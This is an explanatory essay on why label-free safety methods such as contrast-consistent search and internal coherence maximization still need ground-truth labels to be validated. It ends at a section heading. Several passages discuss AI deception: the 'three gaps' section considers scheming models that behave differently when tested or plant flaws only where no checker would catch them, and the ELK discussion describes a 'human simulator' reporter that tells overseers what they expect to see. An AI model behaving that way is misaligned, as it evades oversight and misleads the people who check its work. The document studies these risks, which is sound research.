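# Ground-truth labels needed to validate label-free safety methods

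## Why methods that train without labels are still tested with them

Label-free safety methods check or steer an AI system by learning from data that nobody has marked with correct answers. Most machine learning needs such answers, called labels. People mark each example with the right output and adjust a model until it reproduces the labels. This works badly where people do not know the right output or are wrong about it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They proposed looking for the answer inside the model instead of relying on raters. Other researchers have since built more methods on this idea, and they test nearly all of them by comparing the output with labels.

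The running example is deciding whether a function (a named block of program code) contains a security flaw that no reviewer can find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes two such flaws, both found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The other was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, where every reviewer and every automated testing tool had missed it for 16 years.

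### Ground truth and what stands in for it

The ground truth for a function is whether it contains a given flaw, known or not. A gold label is the recorded answer that researchers treat as ground truth when they score a method, and it can be wrong. Large collections of flawed code usually get their labels from repair history. When developers fix a security hole, the dataset's builders mark the functions that the fix changed as vulnerable, although a fix often also changes code that wasn't flawed. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) audited all 35,849 functions marked vulnerable in three popular datasets. AI agents tried to trigger each alleged flaw in the old version of the code and then in the repaired version. The audit confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0% and left 22.3% undecided. The agents could not measure the rest.

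Some cases remain undecided because a failed attack is weak evidence, since the agents may have missed the right input. The opposite label, "clean", is even less reliable. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which presents another dataset of this kind, acknowledges that functions no fix has changed may contain unknown flaws.

The usual substitute for ground truth is human judgment. Specialists read the code, and their verdict becomes the gold label. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that one corpus took 600 hours of work by a team of four professional security researchers. These labels record only what the specialists concluded, which will match the ground truth for most code but will always be wrong when the code has a flaw that no reviewer can find.

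### What goes in and what comes out

Label-free methods fall into three families. One of them, unsupervised elicitation, uses a model to answer a set of unlabelled questions. The model is often a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further on human demonstrations or ratings. In the code example, researchers would pair each function with the claim "this function contains a flaw" and get back true or false.

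*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a search algorithm to label examples. The algorithm gives a few examples random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, favouring sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It also enforces simple rules of logic, for instance that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be right.

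Burns and colleagues instead train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. They feed in every question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and the probe turns the two sets of activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answer given is true. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

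(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Neither term of the formula uses the correct answers. The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term is small when one of the probabilities is close to zero, which rules out the useless solution of answering 0.5 to everything.

An anomaly detector compares a new case with a trusted set of cases that people have accepted as normal, and scores how far the new case departs from them. For example, it might record a coding model's activations while the model writes functions that reviewers have passed, then flag any function during which the activations look different. Nobody has to supply an example of a hidden flaw, but people still decide what counts as normal. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that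 without an explicit definition of normality, domain experts often draw the boundary. If the reviewers passed a flawed function, the detector treats the flaw as normal.

Concept discovery starts from activations over a large body of text and produces a list of unnamed internal features. People then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it strongly. One feature might be active on functions that mishandle memory, for example. To score the groups that an unsupervised method finds, someone has to match them with named categories. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) compares nine ways of formalising concepts on a set of human categories. It scores its six unsupervised methods using the pairing of groups and categories that gives the most agreement, so it needs labels both to choose the pairing and to compute the score.

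### The argument, and how far it reaches

The difficulty common to all of these methods fits in four steps.

1. People want a label-free method for tasks on which nobody can supply reliable labels.
2. The evidence that the method works is agreement between its output and labels.
3. The evidence therefore comes from tasks on which people had labels and did not need the method.
4. Carrying the result over to the tasks for which people want the method requires an assumption about how the two kinds of task are related.

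In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built test sets on which existing elicitation methods do much worse than on the usual ones. They scored every method against the ground-truth labels of a held-out test set, but acknowledged that "this information would not be available for real tasks that are beyond human capability".

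A theorem supports the fourth step. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data from old labelled data and new unlabelled data only if some further assumption fixes how labels depend on inputs in the new data.

In a hypothetical labelled set, half the functions are flawed, and a detector flags 90% of the flawed ones and 30% of the clean ones. Its accuracy is 80%, and three in four of its flags are right. On new, unlabelled code, it flags 36% of functions. If flagged and unflagged functions are each as likely to be flawed as before (covariate shift), accuracy on the new code is 83%. If instead flawed and clean functions each look as they did and only their proportions have changed (label shift), 10% of the new functions are flawed, accuracy is 72%,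 and three in four of the flags are wrong. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which accuracy is correct.

Steps 1 to 4 by themselves describe ordinary extrapolation. Every test in science happens somewhere other than where people use the result, and engineers trust instruments outside the exact conditions of calibration. The assumption may be a good one, and people can argue for it and test it at intermediate points where labels still exist.

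Testing against human labels is circular only when the human judgment used for scoring is the judgment the method is meant to surpass. Suppose reviewers' verdicts are the gold labels and the reviewers are wrong about 10% of functions. A detector that is always right then scores 90%, while one that copies the reviewers scores 100%. When the better detector finds a flaw the reviewers missed, it is scored as a false alarm. Because every improvement on the reviewers counts as an error, such testing cannot show that the method surpasses them.

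Wen and colleagues' experiments include both situations. One of their tasks is to say which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless, and the gold label is the majority vote of four people. A model trained on the algorithm's own labels agreed with that vote 68.0% of the time, against 65.5% for a model trained on single human annotations. This is evidence that the method tracks the majority better than training on one person's opinion does. It cannot be evidence that the method judges better than the majority. (For helpfulness one may doubt that there is a truth beyond what people would say on reflection. For a flaw in code there plainly is.)

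Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The gold labels came from the bloggers' own reports of their gender, so they didn't depend on anyone's ability to infer it from the text. Five hired annotators got about 60% right, and the method got about 80%. The labels therefore made it possible to measure the method outperforming people, although these people were freelancers, not specialists in the task.

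A tool can also confirm some flaws in code without a reviewer's judgment. A memory checker, for example, can detect faulty memory access while a program runs. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic model produced 112 bug reports on the Firefox browser this way and that all of them were real. But a clean run does not show that a program has no flaws, so nobody can calculate what share of them the model missed. Memory checkers also don't cover every kind of flaw. To determine whether a program lets the wrong person read a file, someone has to specify who should have access.

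### Four uses of labels

"Label-free" normally refers to training alone. Labels have three further uses: choosing settings, scoring, and monitoring in use.

People can still influence training when there are no labels. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that in computer vision, the photographer's framing and the curator's selection shape what a model learns from unlabelled images. Lao responds to the objection that all learning involves human choices, and that the distinction is therefore only verbal, by saying that this is a reason to state the choices. Burns and colleagues used labels to balance their datasets so that each answer was equally common, then gave the data to a method that uses no labels.

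The use of labels that readers most easily overlook is choosing settings. The Burns probe separates true statements from false ones but doesn't determine which group is true. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the more accurate one. Their average accuracy was 71.2%; with every reading reversed, it would have been 28.8%. They also describe a way to choose the reading that, in principle, needs no labels. Canavan and colleagues likewise used labels to pick the direction of their unsupervised probes, and they took activations from the network layer where the Burns method did best on a maths benchmark. Wen and colleagues used no validation data for one setting, the weight that balances predictability against logic. They adjusted it by how fast the search ran.

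In anomaly detection the settings matter even more. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in one standard detector's performance, depending on how many neighbouring cases it compares each new case with. Röchner and colleagues find that existing ways of choosing settings without labels help only a little, and many researchers therefore use labels. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) used labels to guide the settings and acknowledges that the detectors it lists as unsupervised "are not truly unsupervised".

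The four-step argument concerns the use of labels for scoring. Besides accuracy, the common measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a flawed function, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Computing AUROC requires labelled cases of both kinds, and mistakes in those labels can inflate a method's score. When Zhang and Chen re-scored five existing flaw detectors on corrected labels, all five did worse on both datasets tested, which suggests that the detectors had partly learned the errors in the old labels.

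Monitoring a method in use means checking whether it still gives right answers, which takes new labels for the cases it is handling. Carlini and colleagues had professional reviewers validate bug reports before sending them to the software's maintainers, but wrote that they might eventually have to relax that requirement because thousands of candidate flaws were waiting. If no reviewer can judge a case, the method may fail silently, giving wrong output without any sign of error. Canavan and colleagues say that in one application, detecting AI law-breaking that humans would not notice, silent failures could continue until the method fails catastrophically.

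### Three gaps between test and use

The assumption in the fourth step has to bridge three separate gaps, and evidence about one says little about the others.

Labelled test sets leave a gap on difficult questions because they tend to contain questions that people can answer, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. Wen and colleagues expect elicitation to be limited by the abilities already latent in the model. If the model's activations contain no information about a subtle flaw, no method can extract the answer, but a method may still return a confident "true" or "false". Researchers can measure how accuracy changes as questions get harder, but only up to the hardest questions that have labels.

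Two sets of questions can be equally hard but contain different proportions of each class. Burns and colleagues tested on balanced sets, but real code is far from balanced. One corpus described in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, so about 3% are vulnerable. Canavan and colleagues make the same point about searching for the rare occasions on which an AI system breaks rules. AUROC doesn't reflect this imbalance because it compares one flawed function with one clean one, regardless of how many there are of each.

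Imbalance can also damage the training itself. Before fitting the probe, the Burns method subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from the activation of each one, and does the same for "no", to remove the trace of the word. If nearly every function is clean, nearly every "yes, this is flawed" is false, and the subtraction may also remove much of the difference between true and false. Real data may also contain a property that the model represents more strongly than truth, and questions to which the model has no definite answer.

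The remaining gap is that the model's own behaviour may change. Garg and colleagues hold the classifier fixed and let only the data change, but a sufficiently capable model might behave differently when it detects a test than in use, and its activations might differ accordingly. Canavan and colleagues leave this possibility out of their study, noting that scheming AIs, meaning systems that pursue hidden aims, might intentionally interfere with elicitation. Such a model could write flawed code only where no checker or competent reviewer would catch the flaw. Adding labelled cases to the test set would not expose it, because people were able to check every labelled case.

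## What theory says unlabelled data can single out

A system with no hidden aim can still give right answers where people can check and wrong ones elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how ordinary training could produce such a system. In its example, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted footage and approve plans if it shows the diamond still in place. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera goes on showing it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form.

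### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

The obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People provide the training answers for scenes simple enough that they are sure what happened.

Two different reporters fit those answers perfectly. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. In the training scenes the person would be right, so the two reporters give identical answers. But if a thief doctors the camera well enough to fool a person, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

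A held-out test with human answers would also give both reporters perfect scores. But if the people sometimes make mistakes, training and testing both favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. For flaws in code, the translator reports whether a function is flawed, while the simulator reports whether a reviewer would say it is.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of getting labels for harder scenes. In one, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of, the operator knows which one the plan exploits, while an onlooker may check the wrong ones. A reporter that imitates this onlooker therefore gets some labels wrong. A reporter that imitates an onlooker who checks all hundred avoids those errors, but it will still miss an attack that relies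 on physics no human understands.

AI assistants could also teach people more science, so that operators understand stranger plans. The reporter can then imitate the best-informed person this process produces. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict may be a more efficient way of acquiring some knowledge than any process that also explains it to people, in which case the predictor would still know things that people don't. They also consider searching directly for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a thief, and then nobody could use it to label anything.

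All of these schemes let people label a wider range of scenes, but a reporter that imitates the labeller still fits the labels from every scheme.

This shows that a bad reporter is possible, but Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would find. In their approach, one person proposes a training method and another looks for a situation in which it would fail. If the situation is coherent, they reject the method, however improbable the failure. They want this strict standard because a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could break down soon after AI passes human ability, with little warning and little time to develop another. They also expect the work to go faster, since they can think through simplified cases without waiting for experiments. A counterexample of this kind shows that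 a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how likely it is to fail on a particular task.

### What contrast-consistent search leaves open

Burns and colleagues' probe has no human answers to imitate, so it might avoid the human simulator, depending on what its training objective singles out.

The method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on contrast pairs, which are the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. The probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training minimises the loss, which is the sum of a consistency term, (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², and a confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)². The confidence term would be useless alone, because a probe could minimise it by outputting 0 for everything. The trained probe's answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is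 above 0.5.

Both terms are squares, so the loss is zero only if both terms are zero. The confidence term is zero only if one of the two probabilities is 0, and the consistency term is then zero only if the other is 1. Every question therefore has exactly two zero-loss outcomes, (1, 0) for yes and (0, 1) for no. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to reach zero loss, one for every possible set of answers.

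Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) state this as a theorem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. If h is any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1. The probe's answer to each question is h.

For example, suppose we want to know whether each of four functions contains a flaw. Whether the programmer left a comment in the code is irrelevant to that question.

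| Function | Flawed? | Has a comment? | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Comment probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B | yes | no | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | no | yes | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| D | no | no | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The comment probe is right about A and D by coincidence and wrong about B and C, so its accuracy is 50%, but its loss is as low as the truth probe's. A truth probe that gave 0.9 to the right answer and 0.1 to the wrong one would have a loss of 0.01 per question, so it would look worse than the comment probe.

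The problem remains for real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on any one question reverses the answer without changing either term of the loss. So for any probe and any set of answers, some function gives those answers with the same loss as the probe. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this in which p becomes 1 − p, after correcting the original loss's bias towards low probabilities. Under the original loss, a probe that gives every text the same output does best by outputting 0.4.

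Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way. The example partly supports this. A probe that detected only comments would fail because it would give the same output for both versions of function A, which both contain the comment. Its loss would be 2 on A and C and 1 on B and D. The comment probe in the table has to detect whether the "yes" or "no" at the end matches the presence of a comment, which a model may have no reason to represent.

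Someone who accepts a statement normally rejects its negation, so the feature "this person would agree" is consistent in the same way as truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such features, because knowing what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe helps to predict what they write. A code reviewer's opinion could be among them, so the probe could end up as a human simulator even though no human labelled anything.

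### Which end of the probe means "true"

Suppose the probe does track truth. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns each p into 1 − p, which flips every answer. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one, the loss doesn't change, so the random starting point may determine which of the two probes training produces. Preferring the simpler probe doesn't help, since both are equally simple.

Burns and colleagues' way of choosing the direction without labels uses compound statements. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false group.

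This requires the model to represent whether compound statements are true, and the probe to work on them. It also assumes that the groups are true and false statements. If the probe has instead picked up a reviewer's opinion, the test may correctly identify the statements the reviewer would reject.

### The parallel result for concepts

Concept discovery has a similar limit. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studies methods meant to recover the separate factors that vary across a collection of images, such as an object's shape and position. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the representation.

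Their theorem concerns data generated by two or more independent factors. It shows that there are infinitely many ways to mix these factors into new variables that each depend on every factor but have the same distribution as the factors. A generator that uses the new variables can therefore produce exactly the same data.

For example, suppose an object's size s and brightness b are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. The mixtures u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2 are then also independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. No number of unlabelled images can therefore show whether the underlying concepts are size and brightness or the two mixtures. This example relies on the rotational symmetry of the two-dimensional bell curve, but the theorem also covers distributions without that symmetry.

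To see how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods on seven datasets, with six values of each method's main setting and fifty random starting points. All the datasets record the true factors behind each image, so they could score the results. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest, so even the best method and setting could produce a poor model.

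They then looked for ways to pick out the good models without labels. Measures that need only the images, such as how accurately a model reconstructs them, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Another approach was to find the best setting on a dataset that has labels and reuse it elsewhere. The researchers compared a model chosen like this with one drawn at random and counted how often the chosen model did at least as well:

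| Where the chosen setting was applied | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same measure of disentanglement | 80.7% of trials |
| Same dataset, random measure | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different measure | 54.9% |

Choosing blindly would give about half. Most of the benefit of having labels disappeared after a move to another dataset of simple images, which is a much smaller step than going from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

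These percentages come from small image models and are weak evidence about features in a language model. The theorem matters more here because it shows that any method for finding concepts needs an assumption about what concepts are like. Many methods for language models assume that only a few features are active at a time. This assumption rules out many mixtures, but the features it leaves are the right ones only if the model's own concepts are that sparse.

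### Simple probes and pretrained models

All these theorems cover every possible function, but training does not explore them all. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the unwanted probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never reach them. Locatello and colleagues also say that disentanglement may be achievable in practice if a method prefers some solutions to others and the preferred solutions are correct for the data.

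Requiring the probe to be linear rules out few sets of answers on a small dataset but most of them on a large one. The method subtracts each group's average activation before training, so the probe's weighted sum has the same average over the "yes" versions as over the "no" versions. The sum therefore can't be high for every "yes" and low for every "no", or the reverse, which rules out answering yes to everything or no to everything. If every function is clean, this excludes the correct set of answers. Of the 16 possible sets of answers to the four questions about code, 14 remain, and a linear probe can normally produce all of them because an activation consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. With far more questions than that, it can produce only a small fraction of the possible sets.

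The more important part of the reply is Burns and colleagues' conclusion that truth is often a salient feature in pretrained models, meaning one that is easy to find. They ignored the loss and used the single direction along which the difference between the "yes" and "no" activations varies most from question to question. This did nearly as well as contrast-consistent search. Sometimes even one contrast pair was enough to train a good probe. If their conclusion is right, a theorem about the loss does little to undermine the method, because the loss was never the main reason it worked.

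*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a formal argument for relying on pretraining. It considers a learner that has correct answers for some situations and must extend them to the rest. A standard safeguard is to penalise behaviour that takes many bits to describe. The paper proves that, among such penalties, favouring coherent behaviour with a pretrained model as the prior is optimal in a worst-case sense and in the limit. This penalty can still produce wrong answers. If pretraining has made a common misconception easier to predict than the truth, the misconception may be the more coherent choice on questions far from any labelled one.

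The reply therefore has to assume that truth is the feature the probe and the model jointly favour. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies an implicit assumption in contrast-consistent search that the model's knowledge is the most salient feature left once the trace of "yes" and "no" is gone. This is an empirical claim about a particular model and set of questions, and it can be false. In Canavan and colleagues' tests on data with competing features, most methods found the more salient feature, whether or not the prompt had asked about it.

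Truth may be simpler than anyone's opinion about it only when the predictor is small, which weakens one defence of the assumption. Christiano and colleagues compared the complexity of their two reporters. The human simulator has to contain a complicated model of human reasoning, but the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator has to connect the predictor's concepts with human ones, which may get harder as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like ours. A preference for simplicity might therefore select the translator in a small system and the simulator in a large one, and good results on the small system would not reveal the change.

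Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason through the scene as a person would. The penalty fails if the training questions are so easy that the simulator needs little computation to answer them. They left open whether better questions would fix this. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator can also get this reward. When the footage is compatible with several stories, it can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one.

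Burns has suggested a more modest approach. If a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all and then work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reject this approach, doubting that the list would be short. If it had eight entries, three correct yes-or-no answers could be enough to single out the right one, provided each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates. But to separate what is true from what the best reviewers would say, the reviewers must get at least one of the questions wrong, and the answer to that question has to come from another source, such as a working attack on the code.

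## Benchmarks whose labels are hidden from the method

Whether a model represents truth more strongly than competing features depends on the model and the questions, so researchers check this using questions with known answers. They run the label-free method on an ordinary benchmark without its labels, then use the labels to count how many answers the method got right.

Researchers usually compare a label-free method's accuracy with two other scores. One comes from zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model each question without examples. The other comes from training the model on the gold labels and serves as a ceiling. If zero-shot prompting gets 60% right and training on gold labels gets 80%, a label-free method that gets 75% has closed three quarters of the gap.

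The comparison is fair only if no information about the labels reaches the method before scoring. Deleting the label column doesn't guarantee this, because people who know the labels also assemble the questions and choose the settings.

### The first scores, in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, their probe trained on "yes" and "no" versions of each question, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was favourable, sorting news by topic and answering questions about a passage. They used six language models but left one, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

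| Method | Average accuracy over five models |
|---|---|
| Direct questions | 62.8% |
| Direct questions, answers balanced | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on gold labels | 83.7% |

For the balanced baseline, the threshold for "yes" was moved until the model gave each answer half the time. This helps because the datasets had equal numbers of each answer, so even the baseline benefits from a fact about the labels. The probe closed about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling. On one model, RoBERTa, it scored two points lower than asking the model directly.

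A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy when tested on other datasets, so it must have found something more general than a quirk of product reviews. But that could still be what people would agree with rather than what is true, because the gold labels on these datasets rarely distinguish the two.

Burns and colleagues also tested the method in a situation closer to its intended use, in which a model's output is wrong but its activations still contain the right answer. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe used activations from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the question. When it instead used activations from the decoder, which produces the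 answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues had chosen the encoder without using labels, because the probe's training loss was generally lower there.

The result is weaker than it looks because, according to a footnote in the paper, the models behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct. The unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate falsehoods while representing the truth.

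The experiment to show that even one contrast pair can be enough to train a good probe also relied on labels. For each model and dataset, it used the prompt wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

### How internal coherence maximization searches for labels

In June 2025 Wen and colleagues got much closer to the ceiling with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses the model's output probabilities and ignores its activations. It looks for the set of labelled examples D with the highest score:

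U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog, calls the sum mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the algorithm hides the label yᵢ, shows the model every other example with its label, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The sum is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. I(D) is the number of contradictions among the labels, and α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to I(D).

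This example uses four claims: 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 6 = 15 and 9 + 6 = 14. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 50, the researchers' starting value.

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the rest | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four true | 0.980 | −0.08 | 2 | −6.0 |
| Right answers true, wrong ones false | 0.975 | −0.10 | 0 | −5.1 |
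| Wrong answers true, right ones false | 0.600 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |

Marking every claim true gives the most predictable labels, because a model shown three claims marked true will predict that the fourth is true as well. This labeling fails because it marks two different answers to the same sum as true, which is a contradiction. Reversing the correct labels causes no contradiction, but the resulting pattern is hard for a model that can add to predict.

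As in contrast-consistent search, the score does not measure whether the labels are true. The correct labels score highest here because the model recognises correct arithmetic more easily than any other consistent pattern. On code, a typical reviewer's verdicts could score highest for the same reason.

With n true-or-false examples there are 2ⁿ sets of labels, far too many to score. The algorithm therefore searches step by step:

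1. It gives a few examples random labels.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two clashing examples and looks for the one with the best score.
4. It computes the change in U, written Δ. If the score has risen, it keeps the new labels. If not, it keeps them with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.
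5. It returns to step 2 until it has labelled the whole set.

Step 4 lets the search escape poor early choices. The temperature starts at 10, where the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5. At a temperature of 1, the chance is below 1%. In one test, the researchers made every starting label wrong, and accuracy on the finished task fell only moderately.

The finished labels then take the place of gold labels, either as training data or as worked examples in a prompt.

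### Scores close to the ceiling

The researchers ran the algorithm on Llama base models, Meta's openly available models before any training as assistants. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model has to say whether a proposed solution is correct. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model has to pick the better of two replies to a user, and in the author-gender task it has to pick the blog post written by a man.

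| Task | Direct questions (approximate) | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold labels) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotations) |
| Author gender | 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold labels) |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the method closed more than 95% of the gap. Its lead on Alpaca is less certain because the test set has 933 examples, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the method appears to have at least equalled single annotators there.

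Such results could come from labels accidentally leaking to the method. To guard against this, the researchers ran the algorithm on copies of the data files that contained no labels. They also reported an independent replication.

Another worry is that models can do well on these benchmarks even with bad labels, so any roughly accurate set would work as well as the algorithm's. To test this, the researchers corrupted gold labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as the algorithm's. The algorithm's labels always gave much better results. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, so even the mistakes follow a pattern the model can use. If so, the accuracy of the labels doesn't fully determine how well a model learns from them. The experiment required gold labels, because the researchers couldn't have matched the two error rates without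 them.

The labels may also have been hidden from the method but not from the model. GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public, and Llama's training text may have included their answers. The researchers could not inspect that text. They argue that memorisation is unlikely because the models did little better than guessing on direct questions, and because they had changed the format of both datasets. But the low scores on direct questions are weak evidence against memorisation. The researchers interpret the rise from 48% to 77% on GSM8K as ability that direct questions fail to bring out, and direct questions could fail to bring out memorised answers in the same way.

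They also ran contrast-consistent search on three of the tasks, where it scored 67.0% on GSM8K, 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 53.0% on Alpaca. For each task they reported the most accurate layer of the network and the more accurate of the two probe directions, which can't be identified without labels. This selection favours contrast-consistent search, so it makes ICM's lead more convincing, but someone without labels could expect the probe to score lower.

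### How labels and human judgment re-enter

The gold labels involve judgment. A GSM8K solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the intermediate steps. The labels used to score one model's judgment therefore depend partly on the judgment of another model. For Alpaca, the gold labels came from a majority vote.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) reports a more direct leak in TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues say their consistency rule forbids marking two different answers to one question as correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments instead used a rule built from the gold labels, which required two answers to get the same predicted label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

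One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label. If a consistency rule requires these answers to share a label, a model that correctly marks London as wrong also gets the other three right, even if it has no information about them. No one could write such a rule for a question nobody can answer. This leak of label information probably doesn't explain most of the score, since accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when the original researchers removed the consistency rule.

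Benchmark creators can also use the answers to construct test items. Each author-gender pair contains one post by a man and one by a woman, so whoever made the pairs had to know both authors' genders. The rule that exactly one post in each pair is by a man is therefore always correct. If the authors' genders were unknown, nobody could build the pairs or apply the rule.

The largest experiment used a judge in place of gold labels. Companies often train assistants with a reward model, which scores replies so that training can favour the better ones. The researchers took nearly 400,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had used to train a released model and discarded the human ratings. ICM labelled 6,000 pairs, which were used to train a reward model that labelled the rest. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the final label-free version scored 75.0%, against 72.2% for one trained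 on the human ratings.

They then used each reward model to train an assistant and compared the two assistants' replies. The reward model used in training the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the replies, and it rated the label-free assistant's higher 60% of the time. In a later version of the experiment, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a production reward model again did the scoring. The label-free assistant matched the one trained on human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

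These comparisons show that the method works at commercial scale, but not whether the label-free assistant is better in ways human raters would miss. A production reward model normally learns from human preferences, so it would probably also reward a reply with errors that raters don't notice.

Wen and colleagues write that their algorithm still needs human input, such as a task description or a written set of principles, because it gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves. They acknowledge that it cannot bring out an idiosyncratic preference that the pretrained model doesn't already represent strongly. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* classes such methods as semi-supervised when the whole training process is considered, although the search for coherent labels is unsupervised.

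### Gold labels that are opinions

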